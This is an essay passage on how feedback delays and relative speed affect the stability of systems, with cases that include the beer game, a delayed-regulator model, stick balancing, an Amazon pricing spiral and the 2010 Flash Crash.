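S′ is the player's target for stock plus the part of the beer on order that the player takes into account. α is the fraction of the shortfall that the player orders each week. β is the fraction of the beer on order that the player takes into account, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players had a value above two thirds. Sterman compares the others to a hungry diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives.

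Two of the factories show how much this matters. One player ordered about two thirds of the shortfall every week and ignored the beer already on order. Deliveries began after three weeks and continued until the factory held 69 cases it could not sell. Another player ordered about a third of the shortfall and counted all the beer on order. This player's orders rose by less than the distributor's, so the factory damped the disturbance.

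Both factories had the same delay. The delay made errors possible, but the size of the swings depended on whether the player remembered earlier orders. Sterman did not vary the length of the delay, so we cannot tell from the game how much a faster supply chain would have helped. It probably would have helped, since players would have had fewer outstanding orders to forget.

Players tended to misunderstand what had happened. When Sterman asked them afterwards to sketch customer demand, most drew a steep rise followed by a collapse. Many were shocked to learn that demand had been flat since week five. A manager who likewise blames customers will probably try to forecast demand better, which would do little to reduce over-ordering.

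Uncertainty about demand does not fully explain the result either. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) ran a version in which every player knew the probabilities of different levels of demand. They also removed the usual operational reasons for swings. Orders still varied more at each step up the chain, a pattern operations researchers call the bullwhip effect.

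Real supply chains show similar patterns. In US data since 1950, Sterman finds that monthly growth in the output of materials varies about one and a half times as much as growth in the output of consumer goods. This is weaker evidence for his explanation than the game is, because rational behaviour can also amplify orders, as when a retailer expects a supplier to ration a scarce product and asks for more than it needs. Sterman also thinks it implausible that managers of real firms forget their own orders. He suggests that they instead lack information about what other firms are doing. A property developer knows which offices it is building but not how many its competitors have started, so developers may together build too many.

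### A late regulator

Unlike the players in the beer game, people supervised by a regulator often have a reason to exploit its delays. In *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, a May 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Igor Itkin, a regulator that acts late faces agents with this incentive.

In his model, a fraction x of the population breaks the rules because doing so brings a net benefit a. The regulator imposes a punishment of size C with a probability p that rises with the amount of rule-breaking, but it responds to the amount from a time Δ ago:

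x′(t) = x(t)(1 − x(t))[a − C p(x(t − Δ))]

Rule-breaking is in balance at the level x* where the expected punishment equals the benefit. Small deviations from x* follow the same delay equation as the reservoir, with gain b = Cx*(1 − x*)p′(x*), where p′ measures how steeply the probability of punishment rises with rule-breaking. The balance is therefore stable only if Δ is shorter than π/(2b). In Itkin's numerical example, 63 per cent of agents break the rules at the balance, and the critical delay is 0.47 time units. With longer delays, the swings grow to a certain size and then repeat, whereas in the simpler equation they grow without limit.

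Itkin then simulated 240 agents in six communities. At each of 500 steps, each agent chose loyal, moderate or radical behaviour. Fixed agents chose at random with set probabilities and ignored the regulator. Reactive agents became bolder as soon as the regulator's alarm was low. Learning agents kept a running score of how well each action had worked, including past punishments. Itkin ran each combination 50 times and labelled a run "runaway" if radical agents exceeded 40 per cent of the population at any point in its second half.

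| Delay (steps) | Fixed agents | Reactive agents | Learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% runaway | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

The reactive agents provide the clearest evidence that delay can destabilise a system by itself. All their runs were stable without a delay, and most were still stable with a delay of two steps, but at three steps 62 per cent ran away. The fixed agents are less informative because they never respond to the regulator, so there is no feedback loop for a delay to disrupt.

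The learning agents complicate the case for speed, because only about 42 per cent of their runs were stable even with no delay. A regulator that acted instantly would still have faced swings more often than not. Itkin attributes the instability at zero delay to the exploration that learning involves.

The word "runaway" overstates what happened in these runs. Radical agents passed 40 per cent at some point, but they never averaged more than 30 per cent over the second half. The runaway rate also depends on the threshold Itkin chose. At a delay of 20 steps, the rate for reactive agents is 100 per cent with a threshold of 30 per cent and 64 per cent with a threshold of 50 per cent, though the order of the three types stays the same. The model contains no data from real regulators, so it can show that a late regulator may cause swings but not how often this happens.

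### Fast replies and cooperation

Speed can also stabilise a relationship between two unsupervised parties. Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea tested this with the prisoner's dilemma in *A Continuous Dilemma* (2012). In this game, each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

Pairs of students played for 60 seconds at a time and earned points throughout. When both cooperated, each earned points at a rate of 10. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 14 or 18, depending on the version of the game, and the cooperator earned nothing. When both defected, each earned 4 or 8. In the continuous condition, players could switch whenever they liked and saw each other's switches almost at once. In a second condition, the minute consisted of eight steps, and players saw their partner's choice only at the end of each step.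 In a third, they made a single choice for the whole minute.

Once players had some experience, the median pair spent 89 per cent of the time in mutual cooperation in the continuous version, 25 per cent with eight steps, and none of it with a single choice. Friedman and Oprea kept the payoffs and the length of play the same, so the difference comes from how often players could respond. They also ran sessions with two to 60 steps a minute. Cooperation never took hold with two or four steps, and with 60 it nearly reached the continuous level.

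Fast replies support cooperation because they leave little to gain from defecting. In the version where a lone defector earns 18 points and mutual defectors earn 4 each, a defector earns 8 points more per unit of time than under mutual cooperation until the partner responds, and 6 points less afterwards. In the continuous version, the median response took 0.62 seconds, so less than a second of mutual defection cancelled the gain. With eight steps, the partner could not respond for up to 7.5 seconds, and it took 10 seconds of mutual defection to cancel the gain. Fast responses also made it less risky to start cooperating, since a player whose offer went unanswered could withdraw it at once.

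For these payoffs, Friedman and Oprea predict a median cooperation rate of 1 − 4.24L, where L is the response time as a fraction of the minute. The formula gives 47 per cent with eight steps, where they observed 50, and 96 per cent in the continuous version, where they observed 89. Its derivation assumes that players will accept slightly less than the best possible payoff. If players calculated perfectly and knew when the game would end, the standard argument is that each would try to defect just before the other, until nobody cooperated.

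This result seems to contradict the worry about flash wars, in which fast retaliation makes things worse. The outcomes probably differ because the players could see each other's choices clearly and could recover from a defection, which cost the partner a fraction of a cent. Mistakes and tests of the other player's attention were common, but after an early defection, pairs returned to cooperation 85 per cent of the time. A commander who mistakes a sensor fault for an attack can't see clearly what the other side has done, and can't take back a missile after launching it.

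Stable cooperation can also harm people outside the group that is cooperating. Friedman and Oprea begin with a computer system that, in the early 1990s, let US airlines change fares quickly and watch each other's prices. According to the US Department of Justice, the system made it easier for airlines to keep fares high, costing passengers up to two billion dollars.

### Delays that do no harm

Some systems are stable at any delay. Itkin cites work by Iijima (2012) on a class of models in which a population adjusts its behaviour step by step, using old information, and a stable mix of behaviours stays stable however long the delay is. Whether delay is harmful therefore depends on how agents respond, not only on its length.

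Delay can even stop swings that would otherwise continue. Reddy, Sen and Johnston (1998), in *Time Delay Induced Death in Coupled Limit Cycle Oscillators*, studied oscillators that swing steadily on their own and also influence each other. Two identical oscillators that affect each other immediately usually fall into step and keep swinging. If the influence takes time to arrive, it can reach each oscillator at a point in its cycle where it acts as a brake, and both come to rest, an effect physicists call amplitude death.

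Delay can stabilise a system, but only for certain combinations of delay and coupling strength. A designer would need to know the system's rhythm and keep the delay within the right range, which is much easier with electronic circuits than with firms or governments. These cases disprove the general claim that delay destabilises, but they give little support to the idea that a typical committee's delay is stabilising.

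### Forecasting and softer responses

People who think deliberation is stabilising can reply that the reservoir operator is unusually naive. Someone who knows that a reading is four hours old can also remember how much water they have drained since then. Subtracting that amount from the old reading gives the correct present level, and the reservoir returns to its target as if there were no delay.

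The beer game supports this reply. In Sterman's simulations, the best rule counted all the beer on order and then corrected the whole remaining shortfall every week. It could correct that much at once because it never ordered the same beer twice. Sterman later wrote that delays in supply chains do cause orders to lag and grow along the chain, but that oscillations are "not inevitable" and come from how people make decisions.

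But the operator's records cover only the operator's own actions. If a storm raises the reservoir by five centimetres, the gauge will not show it for four hours, and the records cannot reveal it sooner. Forecasting is even harder when the system contains people who respond to the forecaster. When Itkin replaced the regulator in his simulation with one that learned from experience but received equally old information, the share of runaway runs fell from 32 to 20 per cent, while the share of milder oscillations rose. With only 50 runs per regulator, the fall in runaway runs could easily be chance.

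A deliberating body can also respond more gently. In Itkin's simulations with a delay of 15 steps, 64 per cent of runs ran away under the regulator with the sharpest response and 16 per cent under the gentlest. By Friedman's formula, if late policy has a correlation of −0.5 with the cycle, a full-strength response does not reduce the variance of income, while a half-strength one cuts it by a quarter. A weak response also passes on less measurement noise.

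An operator with a four-hour-old reading can avoid overshooting by lowering the gain from 0.5 to 0.09 per hour, but the reservoir then recovers slowly. After four hours it is still 6.4 centimetres above its target, compared with 0.6 centimetres for the operator whose reading is half an hour old. That may be acceptable after a wet week, but not if the water is about to come over the dam.

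## The view that relative speed decides

Supporters of the third view think that the length of a delay matters less than which loop the delay is in and how fast that loop runs compared with the others. For example, whether a four-hour-old reading is good enough to run a reservoir depends on how fast the water can rise.

Part of this view follows from the delay equation, in which the outcome depends only on the product kτ. A loop that corrects a thousand times faster, with a thousandth of the delay, goes through the same swings in a thousandth of the time. Speeding up every part of a system equally would therefore leave its stability unchanged. But computers have sped up some parts more than others. Trading programs react in microseconds, while the committee that sets US interest rates still meets every six or seven weeks.

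### Why faster markets might settle less

Markets appear to have become more volatile as trading sped up, even though shorter delays should steady prices. Sinha uses relative speed to explain this. He quotes the financial historian Edward Chancellor, who saw "little historical evidence" that better communications make markets calmer.

His suggested answer is that a market contains many loops with different delays. News of a change in demand may pass through several intermediaries before it reaches a producer, and traders form communities that deal mostly among themselves. When dealings between communities are slow, each community can settle after one disturbance before the next arrives. When they are faster, each community is disturbed again while it is still adjusting, and the market never settles.

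Sinha's model of N traders can show how relative speed might decide stability, although he does not use it for this purpose. If each trader's own pull towards balance is 1, the market returns to balance while NCσ² is below 1. If that pull is ε instead, the condition becomes NCσ² < ε², so stability depends on how strongly traders influence each other relative to how fast each would settle alone. With 100 traders, a tenth of the pairs linked and an ε of 1, the market is stable when σ, the strength of influence, is 0.2. If faster communication doubles σ to 0.4, the market no longer returns to balance. If the traders also settle twice as fast, it is exactly as stable as before.

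Sinha offers this as a possible answer but gives no measurements to support it. There may also be no puzzle to solve. A historian's remark is weak evidence that speed has made markets more volatile, and the review by Tsvetkova and colleagues suggests the opposite for short-term volatility.

### Rooms and cubicles

Ando and Simon worked out a precise form of Sinha's idea that parts settle before the whole in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961). They imagine a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles within each room reach the same temperature in hours, but the rooms take days to do so.

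Suppose that temperature differences within a room close at a rate of 1 per hour, and differences between rooms at 0.02 per hour. After five hours, less than 1 per cent of a difference between two neighbouring cubicles remains, compared with 90 per cent of a difference between two rooms.

The general case can be shown in a square table that lists the strength of the link between every pair of cubicles, with cubicles from the same room next to each other. The large numbers form blocks along the diagonal, and all the others are close to zero. Ando and Simon call a system with this structure nearly decomposable. Each block behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run one number per block, here the average temperature of a room, is enough to describe how the whole system changes.

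Many organisations have roughly this structure. People in one department talk every day but meet other departments once a month, so the sales team can usually find a mistake in its forecast before anyone else relies on it. If software passes each draft forecast to every department at once, the purchasing and hiring teams may act on the mistake before the sales team finds it. Athenarium's *Stacking dolls, hierarchies, and complex systems* quotes Simon and Mie Augier, who describe such systems as having "much denser and more rapid interaction" within components than between them.

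The structure can also weaken gradually. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, related the accuracy of the approximation to the strength of the links between blocks. As those links grow stronger, analysing or managing each block by itself becomes less safe.

But near-decomposability does not imply that faster links are destabilising. Heat flows only from warm places to cold ones, so removing the insulation would bring the whole building to one temperature sooner. Sinha's argument also depends on the parts being able to amplify disturbances they receive from each other. It then matters a great deal whether a part settles before it passes the disturbance on.

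*Simon on complexity* (2013) raises a different objection: small differences can have large effects in a non-linear system, so it may be impossible to separate one subsystem's influence from another's. A weak connection can matter as much as a strong one if it pushes a subsystem past a threshold. For example, a 0.1 per cent fall in one market is usually harmless to another, unless it triggers a large automatic sell order.

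### Growth under delay

In an amplifying loop, delay slows the growth of a disturbance without stopping it. Suppose that x is the size of a disturbance, such as the number of people selling in a panic, and that people react to what they saw τ minutes ago:

x′(t) = g x(t − τ)

Here g is the growth rate per minute when there is no delay. Substituting x = e^(λt) gives λ = g e^(−λτ), or λτ e^(λτ) = gτ. The Lambert function W(z) is the number w that satisfies w e^w = z, so the growth rate with delay τ is λ = W(gτ)/τ. This is positive for any positive g, however long the delay.

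With g = 1 per minute, growth at its long-run rate looks like this:

| Delay | Growth rate per minute | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 42 seconds | 7 minutes |
| 1 minute | 0.57 | 73 seconds | 12 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 0.17 | 4 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 0.05 | 14 minutes | 2 hours 18 minutes |

A ten-minute delay gives someone outside the loop about half an hour more to intervene before the disturbance has grown a thousandfold. If nobody intervenes, the delay only postpones the damage. Each extra minute of delay adds less time than the one before, since a delay six times as long gives only three and a half times as long to intervene.

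The next case is a disturbance that grows at once while the correction comes late:

x′(t) = g x(t) − k x(t − τ)

The correction strength k has to be greater than g, or the disturbance outgrows it even without a delay. It also must not be too large, or the late correction overshoots. A swing that neither grows nor fades satisfies k cos(ωτ) = g and k sin(ωτ) = ω, which puts the longest tolerable delay at

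τ = arccos(g/k) / √(k² − g²)

For g = 1 and k = 2, this limit is about 0.60 minutes, or 36 seconds. The limit shrinks as the correction gets stronger, from 56 seconds at k = 1.1 to 17 seconds at k = 5, but a weak correction brings the disturbance down slowly. As k approaches g, the limit approaches 1/g, which is one minute here, so no value of k works if gτ is 1 or more. The correction must therefore arrive before the disturbance has had time to double about one and a half times.

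This limits one remedy for delay, because the reservoir operator's weaker response would fail against a disturbance that grows faster than the correction. The range of response strengths that work narrows as the delay lengthens and disappears at gτ = 1.

Slowing the growth as well as the correction can help. We can't calculate the benefit by putting a growth rate from the table into the gτ limit, because an equation with two different delays has its own stability limits. But if both delays are equal, the two terms merge into the simple delay equation with a gain of k − g. For g = 1 and k = 2, the limit is then π/2, or about 94 seconds instead of 36. This supports the third view fairly directly, because the correction is equally late in both cases and only the speed at which the disturbance grows in the meantime changes.

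In theory, a forecaster who knows g can get past the gτ limit by calculating how much an old disturbance must have grown by now and subtracting the effect of their own earlier corrections. But this multiplies any error in the old reading by e^(gτ), which is about 2.7 when gτ is 1 and 148 when gτ is 5. The reservoir operator avoided this problem because a reservoir left alone stays at the same level.

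### Broomsticks and pencils

A person can usually balance a broomstick upright on one hand, but not a pencil. Both tip over if left alone, but the pencil falls much faster, and the person's reaction time is the same for both. For a light stick of length L metres, a small tilt grows at a rate of √(3g/2L) per second, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². This gives 3.1 per second for a 1.5-metre broomstick and 9.0 per second for an 18-centimetre pencil.

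*Virtual stick balancing* (Kovacs, Milton and Insperger, 2019) gives the length of the shortest stick a person can balance as (3/4)Gτ², where G is gravitational acceleration and τ is the person's reaction delay. The formula assumes that the person responds to both the tilt and how fast it is changing. By this formula, a person must react within 0.45 seconds to balance the broomstick and within 0.16 seconds to balance the pencil. The product of growth rate and delay must stay below 1.41, compared with 1 in the simpler equation, because a stick has momentum and the balancer uses its speed as well as its position.

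Kovacs and colleagues tested the formula on 27 people who used a computer mouse to balance a simulated stick on a screen. In reaction tests, these people took an average of 0.23 seconds to press a button when a light flashed, and 0.26 seconds to choose the right one of two. The equipment added a delay of about 0.12 seconds, and the experimenters then added up to 0.3 seconds more in steps of 0.05. At each step, they looked for the shortest stick that the person could keep within 20 degrees of upright for 20 seconds in at least one of five attempts.

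The length of the shortest stick increased roughly with the square of the total delay, as the formula predicts. The fit was good for 21 of the 27 people. This experiment tests relative speed better than the beer game tests delay, because the experimenters varied both the delay and how fast the stick fell.

Everyone needed a longer stick than the formula's minimum, at which only one exact response works. Kovacs and colleagues estimate from the size of the gap that people would have lost control if their responses to the tilt had been off by more than about 14 per cent on average. Allowing for a 10 per cent error more than doubles the minimum length, so a corrector that is only just fast enough is unlikely to be reliable.

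Trials with real sticks fit the same pattern. *Noise and Financial Stylized Facts*, a 2023 paper that applies the mechanics of stick balancing to financial markets, describes an experiment in which six people practised with sticks of 39 and 62 centimetres. After two hours, three of them still could not balance a stick for more than 20 seconds. The formula requires reactions within 0.23 seconds for the shorter stick and 0.29 seconds for the longer, close to the limit of what people can do.

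Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, prove that whatever method a person uses to balance a stick, the system amplifies errors in what they see by a factor of at least e^(growth rate × delay) at some frequency. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, this minimum is about 2.6 for the broomstick and 15 for the pencil. The same exponential appears in the forecaster's case.

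Leong and Doyle's analysis is also a good reason not to reduce everything to speed. A stick is much harder to balance when a person can see only a low point on it, because that point may hardly move while the stick is tipping. In their formula, looking only at a point a third of the way up the broomstick raises the factor from 2.6 to about 15. Poor information can therefore do as much harm as replacing the broomstick with a pencil, even if reaction time stays the same. Likewise, a regulator who watches the wrong statistic may gain little from receiving it sooner.

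### Two sellers and a book about flies

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found an amplifying loop slow enough to watch. A member of his laboratory wanted a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook by Peter Lawrence. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new copies, priced at $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95 according to Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011).

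Eisen worked out the cause in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Once a day, the first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's, presumably to offer the cheapest new copy. Some hours later, the second seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Eisen guessed that the second seller did not own the book and planned to buy the first seller's copy if an order came in, so it had to charge more. Each rule made some commercial sense alone, but together they multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, in every round.

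Eisen followed the prices from 8 to 18 April, according to January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011). In those ten rounds, the higher price rose almost elevenfold to its peak of $23,698,655.93. The next day, the first seller's price dropped to $106.23, and the second seller's then fell to $134.97.

The same rise would have taken ten seconds at one round a second. Under the two rules, the price takes 51 rounds to climb from $134.97 to the peak, or just over seven weeks at one round a day and less than a minute at one a second. Whether the price keeps rising depends on whether the product of the two multipliers is above 1, not on how fast the programs run. If the second seller had used a multiplier below 1.0017, the price would have fallen at any speed.

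Speed does affect who can step in. At one round a day, a seller who checked the price list each morning could have ended the spiral at a few hundred dollars. At one round a second, the price would have reached the millions before either seller had finished reading the list. A slow loop gives people a chance to correct it, but they may miss that chance. In this case, no one intervened until the prices had been above a million dollars for at least ten days. The mistake was probably cheap, since hardly anyone buys a book at that price. Mistakes cost much more when a program's orders go through, as at the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost over 400 million dollars in about 45 minutes in 2012.

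Eisen observed that neither program had a sanity check on its prices. A rule against listing the book above $1,000 would have stopped the second seller's price in the ninth round, counting from a price of $134.97. It would have worked equally well at one round a day or a thousand a second. A fixed limit requires no forecast or quick reactions, but someone has to choose a sensible number in advance, which is easy for a textbook and much harder for a share whose value may really have doubled.

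### A corrector as fast as the agents

If people are too slow to supervise fast programs, the obvious remedy is to correct those programs with another that is just as fast. Suppose a marketplace runs such a corrector on a loop like the one between the two booksellers. Without correction, the gap between the actual price and a reasonable one grows by 26.8 per cent each round. In every round, the corrector subtracts a fixed fraction of the gap shown in its latest reading, which may be several rounds old.

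| Age of the reading | Fractions that bring the price back |
|---|---|
| Current round | 0.27 to 2.27 |
| 1 round | 0.27 to 1.00 |
| 2 rounds | 0.27 to 0.55 |
| 3 rounds | 0.27 to 0.35 |
| 4 rounds or more | None |

A corrector that keeps up with the sellers can use a wide range of settings and will probably work even if its designer misjudges the growth rate. One that is three rounds behind needs settings that are almost exactly right. If a round takes a day, that delay is three days and a person could do the correcting, but if a round takes a second, only a program could. So the remedy solves the problem of relative speed, provided that data reach the corrector as quickly as its software runs.

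However, the corrector is a new loop with its own gain. If the fraction is above 2.27, the price swings more and more widely even with perfectly fresh readings. Like the heating controllers that shared a room, several correctors acting on the same gap can together exceed that limit even though each would be safe alone.

A corrector also passes on its measurement errors, and it cannot avoid this by responding very weakly if the gap grows when left alone. If the readings have independent errors with variance σ², the best constant fraction of the gap to correct in the bookselling loop is about 0.48, which still leaves the price with a variance of 0.61σ². Leong and Doyle describe a related trade-off, the "waterbed effect": in a system that is unstable without control, reducing the response to errors at some frequencies increases it at others. A corrector tuned to remove second-by-second swings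 may therefore enlarge slower ones.

Faster checking also produces more false alarms. Suppose a check wrongly reports an emergency once in a million times. A person who checks once a day would raise a false alarm about every 2,700 years. A program that checks once a second would raise one about every 12 days, and at a thousand checks a second it would raise about 86 a day. This assumes the errors are independent, which is pessimistic for a program that reads nearly the same data each time. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove most of the errors, but this is a form of smoothing, so it loses some of the speed.

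The problem becomes harder if the corrector is an AI agent that can change its own settings and strategy. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) derive a condition under which a system with such a controller is sure to return to its target. The agent's delay, its rate of adaptation and its changes of strategy each reduce the system's natural rate of recovery, and the system is stable if the remaining rate is above zero.

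Switching strategies can destabilise a system even when every strategy is stable on its own. In Eslami and Yu's example, their measure of distance from the target shrinks at a rate of at least 0.609 per second under either of two strategies, but each switch can multiply it by up to 2.2. The agent has to stay with a strategy for about 1.3 seconds on average to offset the increase from switching. An agent that always picked whichever strategy looked best at that instant could switch more often than this and lose control. The required wait is longer when the agent adapts its settings faster.

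Their two main simulations show that faster replies may do little to help. In the stable one, adaptation used up 0.120 of the 0.609 available, delay 0.075 and switching 0.197. In the one that ran out of control, the figures were 2.800, 0.500 and 1.971, so removing the delay would still have left the total far above what was available. The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary, so exceeding the limit does not prove that a system is unstable. Eslami and Yu also changed all three quantities at once, so it is impossible to tell which one caused the failure. They used small mathematical models with a single agent, and they acknowledge that these quantities may be difficult to estimate for an agent built on a language model.

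One of their remedies is to let the agent change strategy only when the evidence has moved by a set amount. This slows its changes of strategy without slowing its corrections. A marketplace could apply the same principle by letting each seller raise a price only once a day but cut it at any time. The spiral in the price of Lawrence's book would then have taken weeks however fast the programs ran, and a seller who noticed it could have ended it at once. But the designer has to know in advance which moves will feed a spiral. If two sellers' programs kept undercutting each other, the cuts would drive the spiral, and the rule would delay price rises, the only moves that could stop it.

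## Did machine speed cause the Flash Crash, and did a pause end it?

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged as falling prices drove further sales, then mostly recovered, all within about half an hour. It is the standard example of fast programs running out of control, in writing on military AI as well as on markets. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the CFTC, which regulates US futures markets, and the SEC, which regulates share trading.

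### From 2:32 to 3:08

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that traders use to bet on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. One contract was worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that day. It traded only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's electronic platform, and no firm was required to keep buying when prices fell.

Worries about European debt had made prices volatile all day, and buy orders were already thinning. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. This was the largest one-day change in any trader's position so far that year. The group's program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished.

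At first, high-frequency traders, longer-term investors and arbitrageurs bought the contracts. The arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought cheap E-minis and sold shares, or units of SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. This spread the selling from Chicago to the share markets.

Shortly before the price hit its low, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had collected. They also passed contracts rapidly back and forth among themselves, which the CFTC and SEC staffs called a "hot-potato" effect. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The E-mini fell more than 5 per cent in the four and a half minutes after 2:41.

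By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's software then halted trading for five seconds. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The fund group's program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the halt, and it sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, as the price rose.

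Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40. Some of the sales came from small investors' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level. By 3:08, the E-mini was almost back to its price before the drop, and most shares were trading at normal prices again.

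### How trading volume fed the selling

According to CNNMoney (2010), the program's central fault was that it sent more sell orders as volume rose. Tying the pace of a sale to volume is normally sensible, because a busy market can absorb more. During the crash, however, fast traders added to the volume by reselling contracts they had bought from the fund group, so the program sold faster and gave them more contracts to resell.

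A simple model shows how strong this amplifying loop could be. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands m times, counting the first sale, before it reaches a buyer who keeps it. If the program sells S contracts in one minute and all other trading totals B contracts, the program sells 0.09(B + mS) contracts in the next minute, so the loop's gain is 0.09m. If the gain is below 1, sales settle at 1/(1 − 0.09m) times what they would be if the program ignored trading in its own contracts. If m is 12 or more, the gain is above 1 and sales keep growing until the program has nothing left to sell.

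Suppose finding a buyer who will keep the contract takes 24 seconds, and fast traders pass the contract among themselves in the meantime.

| Time each fast trader holds a contract | Times it changes hands | Effect on the program's sales |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 3 | 1.4 times as high |
| 6 seconds | 5 | 1.8 times as high |
| 3 seconds | 9 | 5.3 times as high |
| 2 seconds | 13 | Grow by at least 17 per cent a minute |

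Speed therefore matters more here than it did for the two booksellers, whose prices would have spiralled at any speed. Faster resale raises the gain itself, because contracts change hands more often while buyers who will hold them arrive no sooner.

The real loop's gain was probably below 1, the level at which sales would have grown without limit. If the program kept to its 9 per cent, total volume was about eleven times its own sales, so a gain of 1 would have meant that nearly all E-mini trading consisted of the fund group's contracts being traded repeatedly. But many other people were trading on the news from Europe. If the group's contracts accounted for half the volume, the program would have sold about twice as fast as without the loop.

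The CFTC and SEC staffs also found that, within the previous year, the same fund group had sold 75,000 E-minis in a single day, using both manual trading and programs that took account of price, time and volume. That sale took more than five hours, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. This suggests that the selling rule mattered a great deal, although the market was also under more stress on 6 May. A rule that stopped selling below a set price would have interrupted the loop without slowing anyone else's trading.

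### What the fast traders did

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) is the most detailed study of the fast traders. It uses the exchange's record of every E-mini trade completed during the main trading hours of 3 to 6 May, which identifies the accounts on both sides of each trade and gives its time to the nearest second.

They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how much they traded and how much they held. Intermediaries were accounts that bought and sold throughout the day without building a large position. To qualify, an account had to trade at least 10 contracts on one of the first three days. Its net position at the end of the day could average no more than 5 per cent of its daily volume, and its holdings during the day could not stray far from that final position. The 16 busiest intermediaries were labelled "High Frequency Traders" and the rest "Market Makers". Each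 account kept its label on 6 May, even if it traded differently that day.

Among the remaining accounts, fundamental buyers and sellers were those whose net position changed over the day by at least 15 per cent of their trading volume. Small traders traded fewer than 10 contracts. Everyone else, including many arbitrageurs, was an opportunistic trader.

The two groups of intermediaries together never held more than about 6,000 contracts. The fund group's program sold an average of about 2,700 contracts a minute before the halt, enough to reach that limit in just over two minutes. As prices fell, fundamental sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought, and opportunistic traders bought most of the difference. The limit of 6,000 reflects how much risk the intermediaries were willing to bear, so slower dealers with the same limit would have reached it just as soon.

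Kirilenko and colleagues then compared changes in each group's holdings with price changes in the same second and the 20 seconds before it. On the first three days, the high-frequency traders tended to buy when the price was rising and sell when it was falling, at least over a few seconds. This pattern did not change significantly while the price fell on 6 May. The market makers usually bought as the price dropped, but their pattern changed during that fall.

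The high-frequency traders may still share the blame despite this result, because they may have done more damage than usual without changing their behaviour when there were fewer buyers to absorb their sales. A sale of 2,000 contracts matters little when there are plenty of buy orders, but when the high-frequency traders sold about that many shortly before the halt, the price fell significantly further. By then the market makers were holding contracts they had bought early in the crash, which they kept until after the halt.

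The statistical test could also have missed a real change in behaviour, because the fall lasted less than 14 minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues do not draw a causal conclusion from it, since prices and traders' behaviour affect each other.

Their data on ordinary price moves show how high-frequency traders might speed up a fall. On the three days before 6 May, these traders made about 34 per cent of the sales that filled waiting buy orders at the best available price. Their share was 55 per cent for the last 100 contracts before that price dropped, but only 15 per cent for the first 100 at the new, lower price. They often filled the last buy orders at the old price before slower traders could withdraw them, and they behaved similarly on 6 May. This could have made each price drop come sooner, but the figures cannot show whether high-frequency traders pushed the price down or correctly predicted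 that it would fall.

Earlier versions of the paper, which circulated from 2010, concluded more bluntly that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made the volatility worse through their response to the selling. The published version concludes that these traders did not significantly alter how they managed their holdings. Both conclusions can be true, but they give different impressions, and people who cite the paper can pick whichever suits them. The official account does not independently confirm either, because the CFTC and SEC staffs drew partly on the first version. All four authors had also worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

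### Broken links and false orders

Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, thought the official findings identified "no one culprit". In *Crash Cart* (2010), he pointed to a nervous market in which sellers were already struggling to find buyers when the fund group's order arrived. Later work has added two more possible causes.

Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen argue in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (working paper, 2016) that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash and the recovery. Arbitrageurs normally let a seller in Chicago reach buyers in the share markets. If they stop trading, the buyers in one market must absorb all the selling, and the price there has to drop much further to attract enough of them.

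On this account, a failure of fast connections made the crash worse. This does not fit Sinha's suggestion that markets become less stable as their parts interact faster, although fast links can spread a disturbance through the whole system or help absorb it. It is also hard to tell whether the breakdown caused the crash or resulted from it. Arbitrageurs may have withdrawn because prices were moving too fast to trust.

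Menkveld and Yueshen also found that about half of the fund group's orders were limit orders, which set a minimum price, and half were market orders, which accept the best price available. Nanex, a firm that sells market data, claims instead that the group never sent orders that could execute at once. If Nanex is right, the program waited for buyers and put less pressure on the price than the size of the sale suggests.

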